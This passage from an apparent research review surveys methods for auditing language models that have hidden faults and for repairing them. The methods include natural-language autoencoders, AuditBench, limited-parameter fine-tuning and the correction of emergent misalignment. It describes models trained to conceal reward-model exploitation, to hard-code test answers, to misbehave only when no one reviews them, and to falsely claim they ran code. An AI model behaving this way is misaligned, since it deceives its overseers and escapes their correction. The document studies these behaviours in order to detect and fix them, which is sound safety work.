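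In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could reveal the motive without that data. They used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in two stages. The first stage trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

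The auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigated the target with different combinations of tools. It won if its report established that the target knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. A report that only identified the habits, such as the chocolate, did not count as a win.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12 and 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even if they had other tools for reading activations. In a typical win, the agent first got the target to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA text that described the habit as a known reward model bias. The SAE had latents for individual habits, including adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

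Agents with an NLA did not find significantly more of the odd habits, but the NLA helped them see what the habits had in common. It therefore supplemented questioning rather than replacing it.

NLAs also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. But agents did better still when they could search only the first-stage data, which contained the Oxford documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no added benefit. Agents with all the data did worse because they searched mainly the later stages, where they apparently expected misalignment to come from.

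A win rate of 12 to 15 percent is low, but a developer can repeat the audit. If the runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one correct diagnosis 72 to 80 percent of the time, though the developer would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

The NLA also had some advantages that a real investigation might lack. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward model bias. The text from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. NLAs also start as copies of the target, so this one's parameters held some knowledge of the Oxford documents. This advantage is fair, since an NLA for a real audit would probably start the same way, but it's unclear how much of the text comes from the activation and how much from the NLA's own knowledge. One check would be to run the same NLA on activations from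 an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the text still mentioned reward model biases, the NLA's own knowledge would be the likely source.

### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

A game with one faulty model can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a collection of 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours range from flattery, which appears in almost every conversation, to narrow ones such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. All the models also had training that made them less likely to admit to their behaviour.

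The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tools available in addition to chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Three query-only tools with automated prompt writing | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
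| The same three tools, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts of audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools query the target outside the usual conversation format, where its training to conceal the behaviour may have less effect. A helper model writes varied prompts, and the agent receives all the replies at once. The same tools were useless when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so their success depended on the automation.

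Tools that read or changed activations did worse than these three on every type of model. However, the comparison wasn't quite even, because the SAE and two other tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, while the helper model could tailor its prompts to a hint from the agent. If a behaviour appears only in discussions of Russia, activations from general prompts may contain little sign of it. A fairer test would apply the SAE to the helper model's prompts too.

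The agents also failed to use good evidence. One model wrote programs that contained the answers to particular test cases instead of solving the problem. The SAE produced latents about the input and output formats of programming competitions, which were a strong hint of this behavior, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. They also misread evidence from questioning. Petri's summaries accurately described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

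In other cases, a tool distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with only chat, and many of those questions followed up ideas from the summaries. In 41 of 64 runs, they noticed that a model deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 runs for agents with only chat. But they found a model's concern for animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with only chat. Steering models towards honesty hurt the agents' results most, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

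These figures therefore measure both what a tool can reveal and how well a particular agent uses it. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a stronger one might have recognised the hint about programming competitions.

AuditBench also can't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included benign models in a test of Anthropic's pre-release audits. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign models. But Anthropic hadn't trained the three saboteurs to hide what they did, so they were easier to catch than the models in AuditBench.

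### How the researchers planted the fault

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a model had shown it. To discourage confessions, they then trained some models on replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the rest with a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

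These choices strongly affected which tools worked. With the weaker training against confessions, the five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for document-trained models and made almost no difference for conversation-trained models. With the stronger training, they reduced success by between 3 and 4 percentage points for both types. On the most difficult models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

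One of the document-trained models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. Agents with chat alone identified this in 1 of 16 runs. An SAE raised that to 8, because it showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agents then asked about AI policy. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. Two of the automated query tools raised it to 15. The clue was therefore present in both the activations and the model's answers to the right prompts.

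Karvonen and colleagues, who built the CHIVE system, offer an explanation for such successes. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in its activations even in conversations unrelated to the fault, so an investigator can look for an active concept that isn't in the prompt. An ordinary fault usually depends on something that is in the prompt, such as the names of two parameters, so no unrelated concept stands out.

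An accident in another experiment supports this explanation. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", another tailored its advice to the user's gender, and the third followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt. In an early draft, they trained the first two kinds only on examples related to the secret, and tools that read activations were unrealistically good at revealing the word. Mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations removed much of this advantage.

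The activation tools still helped after that change. A small auditing model read one ordinary exchange and tried to guess the secret. In most settings, it guessed significantly better when it also saw information from the target's activations. Activations from the original models, before they had learned any secrets, gave no benefit except for the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The improvement therefore came from the target having learned the secret, not simply from giving the auditor more to read.

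When the auditor asked for the secret directly, however, the best query-only methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for both the user's gender and the encoded instructions, better than any method that used activations. Almost no method recovered the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations contain no trace of it. They also concede that a person might have learned the secrets by continuing the conversation.

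### When the answers give little away

Questioning doesn't always succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. But if good questions could have revealed a fault, it's hard to know how much an inspection tool helped to find it.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by limiting the number of questions and controlling what the model says about itself. They trained 720 copies of a small open model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input lists ten facts, for instance about a car for sale, and the rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of them. A rule might approve cheap Toyotas and expensive BMWs of any colour. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to explain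 a false rule based on entirely different facts, and the rest learned no explanations.

The investigator, GPT-5.1, saw ten inputs with the target model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output for those inputs. It wrote down what it thought the rule was, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the average percentage of the target's answers that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

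| What the investigator used | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten examples | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
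| Examples and the assumption of a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they gave false explanations or none, two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points. Relevance patching, the better of the two, modifies the gradient calculation to estimate how much each part of the input contributed. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents and circuit tracing, which maps how components of the network affect one another, added almost nothing. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

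The method in the last row required neither a language model nor access to internals. A program generated many possible decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and let them vote on each new input. This achieved almost all of the improvement that relevance patching did where the models gave false explanations, and a little under half where they gave none. This is a strong result for assumption-based debugging, but it depended on correctly assuming that the cause was a decision tree. The researchers had planted decision trees, whereas a developer with a real fault doesn't know what form its cause takes.

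With only three examples, relevance patching did about 10 points better than the examples alone in the conditions without true explanations. The gap narrowed as examples were added, so inspection was partly making up for questions the investigator wasn't allowed to ask. Developers can usually ask their own models as many questions as they like.

Zhong and colleagues also let an AI research agent try to improve the investigator. The agent ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours and gained only another 1 to 2 points over relevance patching.

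### A limit on what internal signals can add

Zhong and colleagues proved a general limit on the benefit of such tools. Let X be a new input and Y the target's yes or no answer to it. D is the record of questions and answers so far, V is the model's explanation of itself, and W is the output of a tool that reads its internals. Write Acc*(D, V) for the accuracy of the best possible predictor of Y that has X, D and V, and Acc*(D, V, W) for the best one that also has W. Then

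0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. A tool can improve the best possible predictions only if it supplies information about the answer that the questions and the explanation leave out.

To prove this, suppose that, without the tool, the best predictor gives "yes" a probability of η. It guesses the more likely answer, so it is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. If the tool's output changes the probability to η′, the average gain in accuracy is at most the average of |η′ − η|. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about how far apart two probability distributions can be, that average is at most the square root in the formula.

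The limit is loose unless the information is close to zero. To gain 5 percentage points, a tool must supply at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information. That is less than 1 percent of the 0.69 nats in the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question, so the formula rarely rules out a modest gain. But if a true explanation already determines every answer, the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve on the best predictor.

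A real investigator isn't the best possible predictor, though. A tool that only repeats something in the transcript can still help her if she overlooked it. She can also fail to use information the tool supplies, as the agents in AuditBench did.

### What a model represents and what it uses

A model reading a description of a black BMW has to represent the colour, even if the colour doesn't affect its decision. A tool that reports "black" would then be accurate but wouldn't help someone find the rule behind the decision.

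For 80 models that judged cars, Zhong and colleagues calculated what the variation in each tool's scores for five of the facts depended on. With relevance patching, 56 percent of the variation depended on whether the fact was in the model's rule. With the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they would predict, only 2 percent depended on that, while 47 percent depended on which fact it was. The logit lens would therefore tend to give "brand" much the same score whether or not the model used the brand.

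Karvonen and colleagues got a similar result with faults that nobody had planted. They gave an agent one transcript and one claim about an edit that CHIVE had already tested, for example that renaming a function's parameters would change how often Gemma misdescribed the function. The agent estimated the probability that the claim was true. Half of the claims were true, and the false ones came from edits that had seemed promising enough to test.

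Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three tools improved the predictions. Across all the settings tried for Gemma, the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one changed by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, and every margin of error included zero. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools than Claude Opus 4.8. The tools still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 worked overnight to improve the prompts and settings.

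The agents paid attention to the tools, which sometimes led them to the right answer, but misled them or missed the relevant fact often enough to cancel out the benefit. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, only 0.6 percent had NLA text that explicitly identified one as the cause of the other.

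The agents were not allowed to steer the model or replace its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The rule was reasonable, but it excluded the methods best suited to finding causes. The result is evidence against relying only on reading activations, but it doesn't show that white-box access is useless for questions about causes.

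### Changing a concept inside the model

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) show what intervention can add. They tested whether language models rely on gender or race in four simulated decisions, including credit scoring and criminal trials. The usual test changes the words in the prompt, for example by replacing "female" with "male" in a loan application. Cyberey and colleagues removed the explicit words and changed the concept in the activations instead:

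**h**′ = (**h** − ρ**v̂**) + λ**v**

Here **h** is the activation for an application, and **v** is a direction for gender that the researchers had computed from other texts. The vector **v̂** is **v** scaled to length one, and ρ is how far **h** lies along it. The part in brackets therefore removes gender along that direction from **h**. The term λ**v** then adds a chosen amount back, with λ ranging from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The researchers fitted a straight line to the model's outputs for different values of λ and used its slope as the measure of bias.

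With Llama-3.1-8B, changing the gender in the application altered the predicted probability of bad credit by less than 1 percentage point on average. Steering gave a score of about 5 points, with men rated as the greater risk. The gap between the two methods was larger in the simulated trials, where the only evidence was a transcript of something the defendant had said. Saul-7B, a model specialised in law, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often than speakers of mainstream English. Steering it in the direction for Black speakers gave a score of 19.7.

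These scores aren't directly comparable. The first is a difference between two groups, while the second is the change for one unit of λ, which has a range of two units. Because the direction for race came from texts in the two dialects, it may also include differences in formality or social class.

The steering scores were more consistent than the prompt-based ones, but still far from stable. When the researchers stated each defendant's race in the prompt instead of using dialect, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones, so the two prompt-based tests showed bias in opposite directions. Computing the steering direction from a different set of texts reduced the steering score from 19.7 to 4.6, though its sign stayed the same.

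Further questioning provided the best evidence that steering had found a real dependence. When Cyberey and colleagues used prompts with strong indirect cues to gender, the measured bias moved towards the steering results. This suggests that steering had pointed to something the original prompts missed. But somebody still had to suspect that gender or race mattered before computing a direction, just as a user of TCAV has to think of the hospital tag.

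### Suggesting a fault and testing for one

In AuditBench and the NLA test, the investigators had to think of the fault themselves. In CHIVE, the agent started with a claim that included both the behaviour and its possible cause, and only had to judge whether the connection was real. A tool can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other. If an investigator has never thought of reward model bias, NLA text that mentions it gives her most of what she needs to identify the fault, but she can't learn from that text how much a particular edit would change the model's answers.

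Karvonen and colleagues accept that activation tools can suggest what is wrong with a deliberately trained model and flag unusual transcripts in a large collection. But they think a language model's guesses are usually enough for investigating a specific odd behaviour. They also argue that auditors suspect things such as test awareness before they read any activations, so the tools only add support for those suspicions.

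That argument is reasonable for faults that an edit to the prompt can explain, which are the only kind CHIVE includes. Inspection should be most valuable when editing the prompt can't identify the cause, for example when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well because of an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues treat their result as indirect evidence about such cases, since a tool that fails to identify known causes deserves less trust when the cause is unknown.

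A method from 2026 tests a suspicion in a different way. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune the suspect model on obvious examples of the behaviour, but adjust only a small random fraction of the parameters that they would normally train. A sound model has to learn the behaviour from the beginning. A model that already has it in some hidden situation only has to show it more widely, which should take less training. The measure is

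R = (score after training a fraction p of the parameters) / (score after training all of them)

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. If training 5 percent of the parameters gives a score of 6 and training all of them gives 8, R is 0.75. A high R compared with a sound model, or with other behaviours in the same model, suggests a hidden fault.

The researchers tried this on five models that misbehaved only if the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten methods of questioning, with 100 replies each, couldn't distinguish these models from five sound ones. Fine-tuning 5 percent of the parameters distinguished all five pairs, and the auditor didn't need to know what triggered the fault. But the fraction has to be right, because neither model learns anything with too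 few parameters and both learn the behaviour easily with too many.

It also worked on seven smaller AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training against confessions. On the larger AuditBench models trained in this way, no tool was much better than chat. But the tasks were very different. The agents in AuditBench had to discover the behaviour, while Kane and colleagues supplied examples related to it, had the original, sound model for comparison, and had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly.

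In this method, the auditor changes the model and then looks at its outputs. This is not quite inspection, because nobody reads the parameters or activations. The auditor could in principle work through a company's fine-tuning service without seeing the weights. The auditor also has to guess the behaviour in advance, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

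The researchers also tested the method on faults that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes states that it has run code when it cannot run any. After the researchers trained 5 percent of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. They knew to test for these false statements about running code because other researchers had already found them with a large automated search through prompts. That search had found no examples of the other two behaviours.

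## Does knowing the cause lead to a better repair?

Developers who discover that a model sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any still have to fix the problem. A diagnosis is worth the effort if it leads to a repair that is easier, more complete or less damaging than one made without it. Knowing what a model wrongly relies on has helped a great deal with repairs, much more than knowing which part of the network produces a behaviour. Some of the easiest repairs require no inspection at all, but they can leave part of the fault in place.

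### Three kinds of repair

**Suppressing the symptom** means adding an instruction or a filter without changing the model, as OpenAI did when it told Codex not to mention goblins. The developer needs only a good description of the failure. The repair fails when the behaviour takes a form the description doesn't cover, or when someone uses the model without the instruction.

A developer can change a model's internals directly by steering it, removing a component or editing weights. This requires knowing which component affects the behaviour, but not how training produced that behaviour. The repair can fail because useful behaviour also depends on that component, or because the network can produce the unwanted behaviour through other components. Further training on good examples also changes the internals, but the training procedure determines which weights to adjust, so the developer needs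 only the examples.

Removing the cause means correcting the data or the reward and retraining the model. This requires knowing the root cause and having access to the training pipeline. It is usually the most expensive repair, and all of that money is wasted if the diagnosis is wrong.

### Where a fact sits and where to edit it

It seems obvious that someone who wants to change a fact in a model should first find out where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They located facts with a method called causal tracing:

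1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and recorded its activations. The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. They added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which cut the probability to 0.001.
3. They ran the noisy prompt again, but copied the original activations back in at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovered to 0.5, for example, those layers would have restored 54 percent of what the noise removed.

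They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Their measure of success was

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had found the fact. Across 652 facts, the correlation at layer 6, the usual place to edit, was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8 percent.

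ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. The finding also held across four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing may correctly locate where GPT-J carries a fact and still be a poor guide to editing it. They tested only simple facts, on models no larger than GPT-J.

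A later experiment weakens the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a behavior is located in the model. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. They picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Steering these heads with a simple direction made the model more truthful than steering 16 random heads, which seemed to be good evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads. They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set. With these edits, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as an edit that could use every head. Five of 24 single heads drawn at random were just as effective on their own.

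Steering can repair a behaviour without changing whatever originally produced it. This doesn't make most steering experiments worthless, because they use fixed directions, which are less powerful than an optimised edit.

### Removing components from a profession classifier

Inspection clearly guided the repair in an experiment that Marks, Rager and colleagues reported in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore match the labels by detecting either profession or gender.

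Their method, SHIFT, used gradients to find 67 SAE latents that contributed to the classifier's answers. The researchers read the texts that activated each latent and judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to the task, including one that promoted language associated with women. They set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies. The table gives percentages on a balanced test set, where guessing would score 50 on gender.

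| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Profession, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Removal, then further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The repair is impressive because it nearly matched the result of training on balanced data without using any balanced data. It depended on components that the researchers could interpret. They tried the same repair with individual neurons, but could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

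However, the researchers themselves judged the latents, and they knew that gender was the problem. Someone who didn't suspect gender might have kept some of the 55 latents. A developer who has balanced biographies can train on them instead, so SHIFT is most useful when such data doesn't exist, for instance when all the X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital.

Most of its successors start from a known fault. *SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders, with the score

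(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (best achievable accuracy − original accuracy)

By this formula, removing the 55 latents would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the test to compare ways of training SAEs. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar repair to an image model, removing latents that are more active on images with a spurious attribute than on images without it. None of this work tests whether reading the latents would have revealed the attribute.

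Removal can also wear off if training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocked chosen latents while fine-tuning a model on narrow data that causes broad, or emergent, misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with more passes, even when the researchers froze all the layers after the blocked one. It disappeared when they replaced the blocked layer's activations with the original model's at each generated token. The behaviour was apparently still passing through that layer, presumably through latents that were not blocked.

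### Retraining only the last layer

Some effective repairs require the developer to know what the model relies on, but not to inspect the particular model. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images have a mismatched background.

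A network trained in the ordinary way on a version of this dataset got 73.8 percent right in its worst group. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, that rose to 93.7 percent. A network that had seen no mismatched images went from 38.4 to 94 percent. Both networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but they gave the background too much weight in the final answer.

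The researchers therefore discarded the last layer, which combines what the network has detected into an answer, and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent on Waterbirds, and from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on a task about hair colour in which gender was the spurious clue. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent on Waterbirds, because the background had been a useful clue in the common cases. Even with more than a million images, the new layer takes minutes to train on one graphics processor.

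The developer has to know the shortcut well enough to collect images in which it fails. She doesn't have to locate it inside her own network, because Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the last layer is a good place to intervene in many networks. Their finding is also knowledge about internals, but other developers can reuse it.

Retraining only the last layer doesn't always work. In one artificial dataset, an easily recognized handwritten digit perfectly predicted whether the picture below it showed a car or a truck, and the network learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to use. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and they got better results by retraining on features from all layers.

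Other methods try to work without group labels. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) learns to detect shortcuts in a model's activations and retrains the model to ignore them. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) adds a single linear transformation to a network and keeps the other weights fixed. It points out that when the bias is unknown, the method has to assume something about it, for example that shortcuts are the patterns a network learns first.

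### Reversing misalignment with 120 examples

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterward, 17.7 percent of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. They then trained it on secure code, and after 120 examples the rate was 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent after 140 examples.

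This repair did not use the model's activations, although the same researchers had found a "toxic persona" latent that strongly affected the misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering away from this latent almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a misaligned Llama model towards honesty made it more honest than the original, aligned model, but lowered the share of misaligned answers only from 40.7 percent to between 20 and 25 percent.

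Developers may be able to prevent emergent misalignment just as easily. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 percent of the task performance.

These repairs may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that some other bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps of corrective training. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so unrelated good examples may have mainly stopped the fault from spreading.

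In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an open model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and it resisted becoming misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and more bad advice could misalign the model again. They used only one model and different data from OpenAI's, so their finding doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but it suggests checking whether the good examples differ from the bad ones in superficial ways such as length.

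In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model looked repaired on the standard questions. But when a system prompt asked it to write its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code data, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o, with neither round of training, gave no misaligned answers.

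That remainder is small, but mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training hid much more misalignment. When 20 percent of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3 percent under the coding prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

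### People correcting models through explanations

Explanations could also let people who can't retrain a model say what is wrong with it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed 15 studies of this approach. In one, crowd workers saw LIME explanations for ten predictions of a newsgroup classifier and marked the words that shouldn't have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier performed better on new text after every round.

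In other studies, people either adjusted the model's weights directly or gave feedback that constrained its retraining. Direct adjustment is quick, but fixes to individual predictions can together make the model worse overall. People also tend to correct only the few features that surprise them most, and people without training choose numerical weights poorly.

These studies show that the approach can work, but mostly on easy cases. A third of them used the newsgroup dataset, and in many the bug was so obvious that deleting punctuation or names would have removed it. The gains were small when the model was already fairly good. Only two of the studies used pre-trained language models. None measured the total effort of producing explanations, collecting corrections and retraining, so a developer can't tell from them whether the explanations were worth the effort.

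### Checking a repair

A developer should test a repaired model on the original failure, on related inputs and on unrelated abilities. Hase and colleagues' measures for edited facts are a good pattern for the first two. If an edit moves Paris to Italy, the rewrite score measures whether the model now completes the original prompt that way. A paraphrase score applies the same formula to other wordings. A neighbourhood score checks that Marseille has stayed in France:

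1 − |p_after − p_before| / (0.5 + |p_before − 0.5|)

Here p is the probability that the model puts Marseille in Italy. The denominator is the largest possible change in p, so a score of 1 means that p did not change.

For chatbots, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour alongside capability, coherence and refusals, since a low misalignment score means little if the model now refuses most questions or writes nonsense. It also compares each misaligned model with one trained on matching harmless data.

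There should be enough related inputs, including some that resemble the data behind the fault. At a failure rate of 0.41 percent, 100 answers would contain no failure about 66 percent of the time, and it takes about 730 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Reading activations might help here. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the model still passed their tests. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment at the same percentage of insecure code. The two studies used different data mixtures, so the match is only suggestive, but the latent's activity may have reflected a fault that the standard questions missed.

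The bird classifier shows how a patch can pass a reasonable test and still be bad. Suppose the classifier adds one number for the animal and one for the background, and answers "bird" if the total is above zero. A bird contributes +1 and a dog −1, while sky contributes +3 and any other background −3. All 400 reported errors are birds on lawns, so the developer adds those photographs, correctly labelled, to the training data. The data contain hardly any dogs on lawns, and retraining fits the new photographs by changing the contribution of a lawn to +3, which makes the classifier label dogs on lawns as birds. Retraining the last layer on balanced photographs instead might shrink the background's contribution to +0.5 for sky and −0.5 for everything else, so that the animal would determine the answer.

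| Photograph | Original | After the patch | After last-layer retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird on a lawn | −2, dog (wrong) | +4, bird | +0.5, bird |
| Bird on a pavement | −2, dog (wrong) | −2, dog (wrong) | +0.5, bird |
| Dog on a lawn | −4, dog | +2, bird (wrong) | −1.5, dog |
| Dog against the sky | +2, bird (wrong) | +2, bird (wrong) | −0.5, dog |

The patch removes all 400 reported errors. It also works on new photographs of birds on lawns, so the classifier hasn't just memorised the old ones. But the classifier still relies on the background as much as before, and it now gets dogs on lawns wrong, which it used to get right. The developer would discover this only by testing dogs on lawns, and she has little reason to do that unless she suspects the background. Even when she can make a repair without knowing the cause, knowing it helps her choose which related inputs to test.
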